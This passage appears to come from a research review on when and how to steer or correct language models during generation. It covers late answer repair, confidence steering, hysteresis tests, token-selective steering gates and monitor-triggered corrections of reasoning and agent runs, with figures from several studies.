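An overseer can also leave the reasoning as it is and intervene when the model writes its answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* tests such a repair. It found that in about a third of a vision-language model's errors, the model had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning. In those errors, the correct option was slightly ahead at the start, with an average probability of 28.5 percent against 26.8 percent for the wrong one. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the wrong option was ahead, and it stayed ahead.

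However, the image still supported the correct option. The researchers measured this by replacing the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one while keeping the text the same. At the end of the reasoning, the real image added 7.4 percentage points to the probability of the correct option and 1.5 to that of the wrong one. Their repair method therefore shifts some of the model's attention from the text that supports its current answer to the relevant parts of the image, but only while the model writes its answer.

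Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.6 percentage points on average. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method corrected 7.2 to 17.8 percent of wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1.4 to 3.4 percent of right answers wrong. A late repair can therefore work, but this one left more than four fifths of the model's errors uncorrected. The benefit also depends on how accurate the model already is. A repair that corrects 10 percent of wrong answers and spoils 3 percent of right ones lowers accuracy for any model that is right more than 77 percent of the time.

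The late repair scored 0.7 points higher on average than the best of four methods that act during generation. Combining the repair with one of those methods worked better than either alone on all five benchmarks, so the two probably correct partly different errors. The repair relies on evidence outside the text, though. In a purely verbal problem, the model can return to the question but has no image to check its reasoning against.

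### Reopening a settled answer

Reasoning models often question an answer they have already reached. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, examined three 32-billion-parameter models. In 84 to 89 percent of runs, the model proposed only one distinct answer and stated it about five to nine times before stopping.

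To influence this behaviour, they had the models rate their confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal. They then subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings to get a confidence direction. Pushing against this direction at a single token raised the probability that the next word would signal backtracking, such as "wait" or "but", by 36 to 42 percentage points. Half of the tested proposals came from the middle of a run, and half were the last before the model stopped.

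When they kept steering after a proposal, the effect depended on which proposal it was:

| Steering begins after | Change in length with higher confidence | Change in length with lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| a proposal in the middle | −1,323 tokens | +2,511 tokens |
| the last proposal | −107 tokens | +370 tokens |

The small reduction after the last proposal is unsurprising, because little text was left to cut. The increase had no such limit, so it is better evidence that making a model continue reasoning becomes harder when it is about to stop. But a longer run may still reach the same answer. Cheng and colleagues studied how long the models reason, not whether they correct their errors, and chose steering strengths that left accuracy almost unchanged.

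Weakly steering models toward higher confidence from the first token lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points, and one model's score on a difficult mathematics competition fell from 80.8 to 75.8 percent. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering brought that score back up to 79.2 percent but shortened the output less. The researchers suggest that early confidence stops a model from reconsidering the steps on which the rest of its reasoning depends.

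### What a test for hysteresis would measure

In ecology, a shift can be much harder to reverse than to prevent. For example, in the model with two stable states described earlier, dx/dt = x − x³/3 − μ, the upper state disappears when μ rises past 2/3, and the system drops to the lower one. Lowering μ back to just under 2/3 restores the upper state, but the system stays in the lower one, which is still stable. It returns only when μ falls below −2/3. This dependence on the path is called hysteresis.

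Comparing the steering strength a language model needs just before a fork with the strength it needs afterward would be useful to an overseer, but the comparison alone would not reveal a second stable state. Suppose again that each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the right answer by 8. In the chair example, raising the right answer to 90 percent takes a strength of 0.9 before "loss" and 2.7 one sentence after it. The later push has to be three times as strong only because the right answer has become less likely.

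A stricter test would gradually raise the steering strength during a run until the behaviour switches, then lower it at the same pace and record the strength at which the behaviour switches back. Researchers would have to repeat this at several speeds, because any system that takes time to respond will switch back late. Slower changes reduce the gap this delay creates between the two switching strengths, but they don't remove a gap caused by true hysteresis. Researchers would also have to repeat the test without the text the model wrote after switching, since that text can keep the new behaviour going by itself.

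Some evidence supports the stable states that hysteresis requires, but it comes from the layers within a single step. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes regions that later layers pull disturbed activations towards. Steering worked better when its strength was chosen to carry each activation into the neighbouring region than when one fixed strength was used. Jacopin likewise found that pushes towards a different fact faded within one or two layers unless they were at least about 1.2 times the usual difference between the two facts.

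### Has anyone run the test?

Nobody appears to have run the full test on an answer that a model reaches by ordinary reasoning. Jones proved that in the modified form of generation, with a fixed prompt and averaged tokens, two stable loops can exist at the same temperature and steering strength. The loop the model enters must then depend on where it starts, so hysteresis is possible.

Other experiments use "hysteresis" differently. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) applies the term to training. It compared models trained only at one setting with models trained first at a stronger setting and then at that one. The second group scored worse on logic, but it also trained for twice as many steps, which could have contributed. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) measured hysteresis in the emotional tone of agents, but the researchers had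 built it in by giving the agents a mood variable with inertia.

*Layered Mutability* (2026) is closer to a reversal test. The researchers changed an agent's description of itself, let it accumulate 50 memories and then restored the original description. The agent's replies still differed from those of an unchanged agent almost as much as they had before the reversal. However, the new description had already changed most of the wording of the replies before the agent accumulated any memories, and the researchers acknowledge that almost any change of context might do the same.

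In the most informative test so far, Liu (2026, *Leverage Is Not Reach*) steered models by pushing along the output of a single neuron, then stopped pushing. One neuron made Llama-3.1-8B multiply when asked to add, and 8 to 33 percent of runs kept multiplying after the push ended. Another made Qwen3-4B answer English questions in Chinese, and 83 to 100 percent of those runs stayed in Chinese after the push ended.

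Liu then gave the second model a Chinese opening without steering it. It continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none of 12 when the opening was normal. The written text was therefore enough to sustain the switch. Liu did not compare the smallest push that causes a switch with the smallest push that reverses it, so the experiment tests persistence but not hysteresis in the full sense.

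Liu also found that the switch to Chinese came later when the push was barely strong enough. It took 96 tokens at the weakest effective strength and one token at a slightly higher one. Liu takes this as a sign of a gradual transition without hysteresis, but the delays don't rule hysteresis out. Long delays also occur just past a fold, as they did in Jones's experiments, and folds produce hysteresis in the ecological model.

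Like the Chinese text, a model's own answer can sustain itself. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) gave models advice after they had answered a question. The models changed their answers 17.2 percent of the time when they could see their first answer and 33.2 percent when they could not. An overseer trying to reverse a commitment may therefore have more success removing the text that supports it than pushing harder against it.

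## Does steering at chosen tokens beat steering at every token?

Steering only some tokens usually damages a text less than steering all of them, and it can keep most of the effect. Choosing the tokens well matters most when only a few can be steered. The evidence comes mainly from attempts to make text less toxic or more emotional, and few experiments measured whether a model reached the right answer. In the most direct comparison, the best gates (rules for deciding when to steer) measured how far the model was from the desired behaviour, whereas an early warning signal would measure how close it is to a shift.

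### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To test whether a gate selects good moments to steer, researchers have to give every gate the same steering direction, strength and budget, so that only the choice of tokens differs. Otherwise a gate might do better because it steered more strongly or more often. Eshraghi and colleagues point out that if steering had the same effect at every token, all gates with the same budget would produce the same average result.

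A gate can beat uniform steering without choosing good moments. Suppose uniform steering pushes 100 tokens with a strength of 30 and ruins the text. A gate that picks 50 of those tokens at random halves the total push, so the text will probably improve. But uniform steering with a strength of 15 also halves the total push. Researchers therefore have to compare a gate with uniform steering at several strengths to show that it offers a better trade-off between effect and text quality. To show that its timing is useful, they also have to compare it with a random gate that applies the same total push.

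### Two gates that measure distance from the target

Eshraghi and colleagues designed two gates based on a direction that represents the desired behaviour. They found this direction with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They compared 200 texts that showed a behaviour, such as toxicity, with 200 neutral texts, and added up the directions of the ten features that were most active in the first group relative to the second.

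Let u be this direction, scaled to length 1 and reversed if the aim is to suppress the behaviour. The alignment s = h·u then measures how close the activation h is to the desired behaviour. The simpler gate, contrastive feature projection (CFP), steers a token when

s ≤ τ.

A lower threshold τ means fewer steered tokens, so the researchers adjust τ until the gate uses the chosen budget. They do this with steering on, because steering changes later values of s. CFP needs only one dot product per token, but it treats a brief dip in alignment the same way as a long decline.

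The second gate, closed-loop adaptive Bernoulli steering (CLABS), has a memory and works somewhat like a thermostat. At each token it calculates

ŝ = (s − μ)/σ

e = 0.75 − ŝ

ē = 0.8·ē(previous) + 0.2·e

p = p₀ + 1.0·e + 0.2·ē, limited to between 0 and 1.

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of s in a set of calibration texts. The shortfall e is the distance from a target 0.75 standard deviations above that average, and ē is the running average of e over roughly the last five tokens. The software then steers the token with probability p. The researchers tune p₀ to meet the budget.

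With an invented p₀ of 0.1 and invented alignments, the rule gives:

| Token | Alignment ŝ | Shortfall e | Running average ē | Chance of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.08 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 65% |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 66% |

The chance of steering jumps at the isolated dip (token 2), drops when alignment recovers, and rises slowly during the longer decline. If the decline continued, the chance would level off at 70 percent. With these settings, the current shortfall therefore affects the chance much more than the memory does.

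A feedback rule can overcorrect and oscillate. To find settings that avoid this, Eshraghi and colleagues assume a fraction φ of any deviation in alignment carries over to the next token, and that steering a token raises the next token's alignment by g. With the settings above, the rule is stable if φ − g is at least 0 and below 1, and if 0.2g is less than 9(1 + φ − g). With φ = 0.5 and g = 0.3, for example, both conditions hold easily, and the memory reduces the long-run shortfall by about 7 percent for a given p₀. Without steering, φ is the lag-1 autocorrelation of the alignment, and the analysis assumes it is constant, which rules out critical slowing down.

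### Results on toxicity and emotion

Eshraghi and colleagues tested their gates on two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with three targets: less toxicity after toxic prompts, and more fear or more sadness after neutral ones. A separate classifier scored the text. The comparison gates were a random gate, one that fires when next-token entropy is high, one that fires when entropy has just risen, and one that picks the tokens the autoencoder reproduces most accurately. All the gates used the same direction and strength, and the measured budgets stayed within 0.04 of the intended ones.

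CFP and CLABS changed the behaviour most for every model and target. At the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times that of the entropy gates and the random gate. The gates' effects converged as the budget grew, because all the gates ended up steering nearly every token. CLABS achieved 89 to 92 percent of the full effect on fear and sadness by steering about half the tokens.

To measure the side effects, the researchers steered Gemma away from toxicity while it answered 200 ordinary instructions. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and a lower value usually means more fluent text. Without steering, perplexity was 23.0.

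| Gate | 20% of tokens | 50% of tokens | 80% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLABS | 22.8 | 23.9 | 26.5 |
| CFP | 23.1 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| High entropy | 24.8 | 28.1 | 36.2 |
| Random | 25.6 | 30.2 | 39.9 |

Steering every token raised perplexity to 41.2. These figures come from a different test than the 89 to 92 percent. Steering Gemma towards fear on the same instructions gave a similar pattern, with perplexity at 25.4 when CLABS steered half the tokens and 48.6 when every token was steered. Fluent text was not always helpful, though. A language model acting as judge preferred the CLABS answers to unsteered ones 56 percent of the time when the aim was less toxicity, but only 45 percent when the aim was fear.

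Entropy is the closest of these measures to a warning signal, because it rises when the model is undecided about the next token. Yet the entropy gates fell furthest behind when the budget was tight, which is when good timing should matter most. The best gates measure only the model's distance from the target behaviour, not whether it is undecided. Huo and Johnson describe tipping as a drifting average crossing a line, which also suggests monitoring distance.

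Part of this lead may come from the test's limit on how far steering could move an activation along the direction. Under that limit, steering an already aligned token could have little effect, which favours gates that avoid such tokens. The limit is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because CFP and CLABS still led on Llama, where steering was about a tenth as strong and the limit probably mattered less.

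The memory in CLABS (the running average) contributed less than the distance measurement (the current shortfall). In a test on Gemma with half the tokens steered, a gate with a constant probability lowered the toxicity score by 0.12. Using only the current shortfall lowered it by 0.21, using only the running average by 0.15, and using both by 0.24. The difference between 0.21 and 0.24 is only slightly larger than the variation between repeated runs.

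None of the targets was a reasoning outcome, which could matter a great deal. A text can become calmer or more fearful gradually, so steering has many chances to work. In the chair example, though, one word largely decides the answer. A random gate with a 20 percent budget would leave that word unsteered four times out of five, although steering earlier words might still influence it.

### Does the gain come from steering less?

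Steering a random subset of tokens can preserve much of the effect. *A Coin Flip Per Token* tested this on the same two models and the same three targets. On Llama, steering half the tokens kept over 95 percent of the toxicity reduction, and steering 70 percent of them kept over 75 percent of the effect on each emotion. On Gemma, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of steered tokens.

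A gate can hardly improve on random choice if random choice already keeps 95 percent of the effect. But in the Gemma test just described, the random gate achieved only half as much as CLABS at the same budget. The difference could be due to the different models, the Gemma test's 64-token limit, or the steering strength. If steering every token is more than enough to remove the toxicity, steering half of them will do almost as well, and all gates will give similar results.

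The same work found that the best strength rises as the share of steered tokens falls, so a strength chosen for uniform steering is probably too low for a gate that fires rarely. Using one strength is fair when comparing gates with each other, but it may understate how well a sparse gate performs against uniform steering. It could also overstate the gate's performance if the strength is too high for uniform steering. Eshraghi and colleagues tested uniform steering at only one strength per model and target, so their perplexity figures do not show that a gate beats gentler uniform steering.

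*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) did vary the steering strength, and compared uniform steering with two existing gates. One gate switches steering on when the activations resemble the undesired behaviour, and the other scales the steering strength according to a probe. On Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B, both gates gave lower perplexity than uniform steering at the same level of toxicity. This is better evidence that gates improve the trade-off between toxicity and perplexity.

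It is weaker evidence about timing, because the researchers measured perplexity on Wikipedia sentences, which are rarely toxic. The gates may have done better mainly because they stayed off in harmless text. Choosing the best moments within a text that needs steering is harder, and testing that ability would require comparing the gates with a random gate that applies the same amount of steering.

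Fereidouni and colleagues also used distance from the desired behaviour to choose which individual neurons to steer. They steered only neurons that reliably distinguish toxic from harmless text, and only when a neuron's current activation looked more like the toxic kind. With the same limit on lost capability, this reduced Gemma's toxic continuations to 0.48 percent, compared with 3.52 percent for the probe-based gate alone and 6.52 percent without steering.

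### Why entropy works in some designs

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, found that entropy was the best guide to when to steer. Their method changes the next-token probabilities rather than the activations. A separately trained value model estimates how good the response will be after each of the most likely next tokens. The method then multiplies each token's probability by e^V, where V is that estimate, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the chair example, if V were 1 higher for "profit" than for "loss", the share of "profit" in their combined probability would rise from 58 to 79 percent.

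Gates, which choose the tokens to steer, were compared on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B using harmful requests and ordinary instructions. At almost every budget, the entropy gate produced better responses than a random gate, a gate that steers only the first tokens, and gates based on attention. In further tests on more models, steering 20 to 80 percent of tokens usually worked best, and steering more sometimes made the responses worse. A reward model scored the responses, and using GPT-4o as the judge gave the same broad pattern.

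This ranking does not contradict the lead of CFP and CLABS, because none of the gates that Hu and colleagues compared measured distance from the target. The studies do conflict on entropy, which clearly beat random choice in the experiments of Hu and colleagues but did not at small budgets in those of Eshraghi and colleagues.

One likely reason is the kind of steering. Changing the next-token probabilities has little effect when one token is already very likely. A small change to a token's logit shifts its probability p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50 percent and about 0.01 when p is 99 percent. An entropy gate skips low-entropy tokens, where this method would have little effect anyway. Steering the activations can still matter at those tokens, because the changed activations affect later tokens through attention.

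The two methods also measure entropy at different moments. Hu and colleagues calculate the entropy of a choice and then influence that same choice. Eshraghi and colleagues steer in the middle of the network, before it has calculated the next-token probabilities, so their gates have to use the entropy from one step earlier. In the chair example, entropy is high when the model is about to write "profit" or "loss", but their gate would respond just after the fork, once the software had drawn "loss". Their experiment was therefore a poor test of whether entropy can identify forks in time.

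Entropy can still be useful when it comes from the previous step. In *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) used it to help decide when to steer a model that describes images and sometimes mentions objects that are not there. Their gate steers when the activation points too far away from a direction associated with using the image, and it becomes more sensitive when entropy is high.

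| Method | Captions with an object not in the image |
|---|---|
| No steering | 53.0% |
| Distance gate | 32.0% |
| Distance gate, set to steer 58% of tokens | 30.5% |
| Distance gate adjusted by entropy, also 58% of tokens | 29.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the distance gate. At an equal budget, entropy removed a further 1.5 percentage points.

Uncertainty may be more useful when the outcome is a final answer. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, studied models that change their answer to a question about an image after a tiny change to the image, such as a slight shift in exposure. They identified the tokens where the model's predictions for the two images diverged, and measured the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. The gap was below 0.3 at 93.0 percent of the 2,775 tokens where the predictions diverged, and at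 11.7 percent of the 88,071 other tokens.

From these figures, a gate that fires whenever the gap is below 0.3 would steer 14 percent of tokens and catch 93 percent of the divergences, while a random gate that steered as many tokens would catch 14 percent. Only about one in five of the tokens steered by the gap-based gate would be at a divergence. That proportion would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers took the divergences from cases where the answer was known to have changed. A tiny disturbance can also be expected to change the prediction where two tokens are nearly tied, and some of the divergences may be harmless changes of wording.

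Jung and colleagues avoid the one-step delay by running the network once without steering, checking the gap, and running it again with steering if the gap is small. For Qwen3-VL-8B on science questions with altered exposure, their method restored the original answer in 64.5 percent of the cases where it had changed and kept it in 87.9 percent of the cases where it had not. They measured consistency, so restoring a wrong original answer counts as a success.

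### Steering after a mistake has begun

Steering that starts only after an answer shows signs of trouble may start too late. In *Steering When Necessary*, Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to estimate after each token whether an answer was becoming untruthful. When the estimate passes a threshold, their method deletes the last ten tokens and steers everything from that point on, more strongly if the estimate is higher. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones.

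| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5 |
| Steering every answer throughout | 76.1 |
| Deciding from the question alone | 72.6 |
| Steering after the probe's alarm, without deleting anything | 62.1 |
| Deleting ten tokens, then steering in proportion to the estimate | 80.6 |
| Deleting ten tokens, then steering with a fixed strength | 82.1 |

Without the deletion, the score fell below the unsteered model's 66.5. Cheng and colleagues conclude that steering after the alarm comes too late. That explains why steering didn't help, but not why it lowered the score. Steering must also have spoiled some good answers, perhaps by changing their direction mid-sentence or by acting on false alarms.

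Late steering did more harm here than in the experiments on toxicity and emotion, where gates worked without deleting anything. This may be because a text that starts out toxic can still become less toxic on average, while a false statement stays in the answer unless the model retracts it. The result also fits the experiment on the book-price question, where steering lost nearly all its effect at the forking point.

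The high score with deletion does not show how much of the improvement came from steering, because the comparison does not include deletion without steering. Deleting ten tokens removes the mistake even if the software then generates new ones without steering. In a short answer, going back ten tokens may also mean starting almost from the beginning. Because the method steers every token after the alarm, it tests when to start steering more than which tokens to steer.

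### A single push at the start

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) steered only the first token. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer school mathematics problems without an explanation, and strengthened one feature of its activations while it chose that token. Accuracy rose from 24.5 to 73.3 percent, compared with 79.3 percent when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. In one example, the most likely first tokens changed from numbers and symbols to "Let", which often begins an explanation.

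They then applied the same push at later steps and measured its effect on reasoning. Only the timing varied, while the direction, strength and budget stayed fixed. The effect dropped sharply after the first step and soon almost disappeared. When they strengthened ten features together, it faded more gradually. Delaying an intervention by even one token can therefore remove most of its benefit.

Part of the decline is unavoidable, because some direct answers are only about three tokens long and leave nothing to steer. The intervention also changes whether the model reasons at all, which is easier than correcting reasoning that has gone wrong. When the prompt already asked for reasoning, the intervention raised this model's accuracy from 79.3 to 84.1 percent, and most other models gained less.

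The result seems to conflict with *A Coin Flip Per Token*, where steering an opening block of tokens worked less well than steering random tokens throughout the text. For fear on Llama, steering a random half of the tokens had about twice the effect of steering a 32-token block. But the software decided once per text whether to steer the block, so at a setting of 50 percent, half of the texts received no steering. In texts longer than the block, block steering also steered fewer tokens on average than random steering did.

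The kind of outcome probably matters too. The opening words largely determine whether a model explains its answer or refuses a request, while fear can enter or leave a text at any point. Similarly, Hu and colleagues found that steering only the first tokens worked fairly well on harmful requests when the budget was small, but poorly on ordinary instructions. Guidance in diffusion models, by contrast, often works best in the middle steps.

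### Predicting whether steering will work

Even at the right tokens, steering can fail because it is too weak or too strong. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small models towards 150 styles and topics, such as using emojis or speaking as a caring friend. They steered every token, tried many strengths, and had a language model classify 1.4 million responses as too weakly steered, successful or incoherent. Only 11 to 23 percent succeeded, depending on the model and the type of steering. The range of strengths that worked was much wider for some targets than for others, and also varied between prompts.

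They then tried to predict the result from the first six tokens. They ran the network on the same tokens with and without steering, measured how the activations differed, and gave these measurements to a classifier. When the direction was a difference of averages, the classifier's macro-F1 score was about 0.8 for familiar targets and 0.7 for new ones. This score balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over the three outcomes. The classifier recognised at least 87 percent of the incoherent responses. When it misclassified a successful response, it most often predicted that the steering would be too weak.

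The first two tokens supplied more than 75 percent of the information the classifier used, so an overseer can often tell very early whether a given steering strength will work. The measurements came only from tokens 1, 2, 4 and 6, so they don't show whether the first tokens are more informative than much later ones.

An exhaustive search generates a full response at every strength for every prompt. Fan and colleagues instead used the prediction to try the most promising strengths first, up to 20 of them. This reached about 98 percent of the exhaustive search's success rate while generating about 11 percent as many tokens.

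The best steering strength differs between prompts, so a comparison of gates at one strength includes some runs with too little steering and others with too much. A gate could improve some of the over-steered runs just by steering fewer tokens, even if it chose them at random. To separate this effect from good timing, researchers could find the best strength for each prompt under uniform steering, then check whether an informed gate still does better than uniform steering at that strength.

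## Does well-timed intervention rescue failing reasoning and agent runs?

Intervening when a monitor raises an alarm can turn some failing runs into successes, and in several experiments it worked better than never intervening or always intervening. When corrections often spoil good runs, much of the benefit comes from leaving those runs alone. The timing of a correction within a run matters more when corrections rarely do harm. The triggers in these experiments were predictions of failure, measures of uncertainty, or learned estimates of how much a correction would help, and none was an ecological warning signal.

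### The break-even sum

An intervention changes the number of successful runs by

net gain = failures flagged × share repaired − successes flagged × share broken.

The monitor from the earlier example flags 120 of 200 failing runs (60 percent) and 240 of 800 good ones (30 percent). If the intervention repairs 29 percent of the flagged failing runs and breaks 10 percent of the flagged good ones, it repairs about 35 runs and breaks 24, which raises accuracy by about one percentage point.

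| Policy | Failures repaired | Successes broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always intervene | 58 | 80 | −2.2 points |
| Use the monitor | 35 | 24 | +1.1 points |
| Same monitor, stricter threshold | 22 | 12 | +1.0 points |
| Better monitor, half the false alarms | 35 | 12 | +2.3 points |

Halving the false alarms while still catching 60 percent of failures doubles the gain, but requires a better monitor. If the monitor's scores are normally distributed with equal spread for good and failing runs, its AUC would have to rise from about 0.70 to 0.82. Raising the original monitor's threshold would also halve the false alarms, but the monitor would then catch only about 38 percent of failures, and the gain would stay at about one point.

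The gain here would be only 5.8 points even with a perfect monitor, because the intervention repairs so few of the failures. If the original monitor triggered an intervention that repaired twice as many failures, the gain would be 4.6 points.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, use a version of the sum that doesn't require counting alarms. Let p be the share of tasks an agent fails without help, r the share of those failures that become successes when the monitor is on, and d the share of successes that become failures. Then

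net gain = p·r − (1 − p)·d,

which is positive only when p is greater than d/(r + d).

In one study, researchers trained a small language model to predict from an agent's steps whether it would fail, with an AUC of 0.94 on new tasks. When the predicted chance of failure passed 60 percent, they either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to its context. Neither method improved any of three agents on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. MiniMax-M2.1's score fell from 64 percent to 38.5 percent at best.

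Intervention did help on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agents usually failed. In a 50-task pilot with a Qwen agent, r was about 12 percent and d about 56 percent, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82 percent of the time. It failed about 89 percent of the time, for a predicted gain of 4.5 percentage points. On all 202 tasks, adding warnings raised the success rate from 5.8 to 8.6 percent.

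The pilot's estimate of d is rough, because at that failure rate the agent succeeds on only five or six of the 50 tasks in each round. Some outcomes would also change if the same agent tried again without a monitor, so both r and d overstate the intervention's effect. Still, the experiment shows that a highly accurate monitor can make an agent perform much worse.

### Choosing which runs to touch

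Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, tested whether it matters which runs receive an intervention when the timing stays the same. They had Llama-3.1-8B attempt 1,319 school mathematics problems in numbered steps and trained a classifier on its activations to predict wrong answers. Just before the model wrote its final answer, they either inserted text that prompted more reasoning or steered its activations towards continuing to reason. They compared intervening in every run with intervening only in the 12.3 percent of runs that the classifier flagged.

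| Intervention just before the answer | Change in accuracy, every run | Change in accuracy, flagged runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Insert "Step" | −1.59 points | +0.91 points |
| Insert a request to check step by step | −11.70 points | +0.23 points |
| Insert "Wait" and a request to check | −30.50 points | −0.68 points |
| Insert "Hmm" and a request to think carefully | −36.00 points | −0.61 points |
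| Steer the last five layers | +0.45 points | +0.76 points |

The interventions came at the same moment in both columns, so the differences come entirely from which runs were chosen. Limiting interventions to flagged runs helped mostly by avoiding damage, and two of the five still lowered accuracy slightly.

Inserting "Step" in flagged runs corrected 26 of 90 wrong answers but made 14 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 12. Based on the share of runs flagged, about 72 flagged runs had correct answers before the intervention, so it corrected 29 percent of the wrong answers and spoiled about 19 percent of the correct ones. If corrections and new errors were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would occur about 8 percent of the time, so the gain could be due to chance.

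The classifier's AUC reached 0.87 with activations from the last reasoning steps but averaged only about 0.63 with those from the first two, so an overseer could not have chosen the runs nearly as well early on. The overseer would also choose less well on other material, since the AUC dropped to 0.64 on a broad set of exam questions and to 0.60 when the model solved school problems without the fixed format.

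Sun and colleagues also tried choosing when to intervene within a run. Before each numbered step, they measured how far the activations were from their average at that step in correct solutions. If the distance at that step or the total distance so far passed a threshold, they steered the activations back. Accuracy rose from 75.4 to 83.0 percent on problems with six steps, but hardly changed on problems with five or fewer. The comparison was with no steering, so it doesn't show whether steering at randomly chosen steps would have worked equally well.

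### Learning where to cut a failed run

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* found that a correction works better as a new user message than inside the model's reasoning. It also studied where to place the message. The researchers took failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at AIME 2026 problems, cut each one at ten evenly spaced points, and generated 16 continuations from every cut. In their example runs, continuations from early cuts often succeeded, but the success rate fell sharply at later cuts and stayed low.

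This could be a fork after which the model rarely recovers, but the length limit may also have contributed. The kept text and the continuation together had to fit within the original limit, which was 8,192 tokens in the main experiments. The same model's attempts on AIME 2024 averaged about 7,700 tokens, so many must have run into the limit. A continuation from a late cut could fail because it ran out of tokens before finishing.

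To find good places to cut, the researchers trained a 130,000-parameter network to score each paragraph break. The network uses activations from a separate language model that reads the question and the text up to that break. During training, they sampled up to eight cuts from each failed run and generated eight continuations from each cut. A cut received a higher reward if more of its continuations were correct, and the network learned to prefer cuts that did better than others in the same run. This training requires only the correct final answers, not labels showing where the reasoning went wrong.

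In use, a second network flagged finished runs that were probably wrong. The method cut each flagged run at its highest-scoring paragraph break, added the message "Resolve this concisely.", and let the model continue. Average accuracy across four models and six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37 to 55 percent. On the same flagged runs, cutting at the learned point worked better on average than cutting at a random paragraph break, adding the message at the very start, or making a fresh attempt.

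Choosing which runs to correct made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy was 55.6 percent when the researchers corrected 64 percent of runs, and 55.2 percent when they corrected all of them. With perfect knowledge of which answers were wrong, it was 55.9 percent. Correcting the remaining 36 percent of runs therefore caused a net loss of correct answers in only about 1 percent of them, far less than the 19 percent in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. When corrections do so little harm, the main benefit of a monitor is to save computation.

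The gain came from the new message and, to a lesser extent, its position. But much of it seems to have come from helping the model finish within the token limit. For three of the models, the method added 14 to 30 points at a limit of 8,192 tokens and 5 to 18 points at twice that limit. At three times the original limit, the advantage disappeared for both Qwen3 models, though DeepSeek's was still 7 points. Retraining the network for longer runs, which the researchers did not do, might have preserved some of the advantage.

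The method also chooses where to intervene by comparing all the paragraph breaks in a finished run. An overseer watching a live run would not know whether a better place was still to come.

### Correcting agents at every step

*From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most complete evidence on timing. It covers 1,864 runs by two agents, based on Gemma and Qwen models, in three environments: ALFWorld; AppWorld, where the agents wrote code to operate simulated apps; and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

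At every step except the last, the researchers replayed the run up to that point, added a correction and let the agent finish. They tried four kinds of correction: the agent's own reflection, criticism from a copy of the agent that could check its work, an action chosen by a stronger model, and advice based on notes about past failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings, including many that followed corrections no monitor would have triggered.

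Correcting a successful run at a random step lowered its score on average with all four methods, by up to 14 points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen on AppWorld. Uncertainty helped identify failing runs there, with an AUC of up to 0.73, but the signals that best detected failure were not the best at finding the step to correct. The most consistent signal for finding that step was the probability the agent gave when asked whether its own step was correct. Even so, when the correction was advice based on past failures, the median correlation between this signal's ranking of the steps and the measured benefit of correcting them was only 0.15.

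Li and colleagues therefore trained a model on 14 uncertainty signals to predict how much a correction at each step would change the final score. Their method, VoS (Value of Steering), intervenes only if the predicted benefit passes a threshold. They set this threshold to limit how many successful runs it disturbs, choosing a limit between 5 and 30 percent on training data. VoS can examine a finished run and roll back to the best step, or decide while the agent is still working. For the Qwen agent, it compared with the alternatives as follows:

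| Environment | Never correct | Correct every run once | VoS after the run | VoS during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 65.5 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld | 52.5 | 69.0 | 78.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop | 62.5 | 63.9 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

Correcting every run lowered this agent's score by 9.9 points on AppWorld but raised it by 16.5 on ALFWorld, where the agent failed more often. VoS raised the agent's AppWorld score by only about one point. It raised the Gemma agent's score by 4 to 11 points, depending on the environment. On AppWorld, existing methods that intervene when a single uncertainty signal passes a threshold raised either agent's score by at most half as much as VoS did.

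Part of any gain could come from giving the agent another chance. To check this, the researchers also replayed runs from the same steps without a correction and subtracted the effect of these replays. VoS remained the best method in 10 of 12 settings, but for Qwen on AppWorld the remaining gain was 1.4 points after the run and about zero during it.

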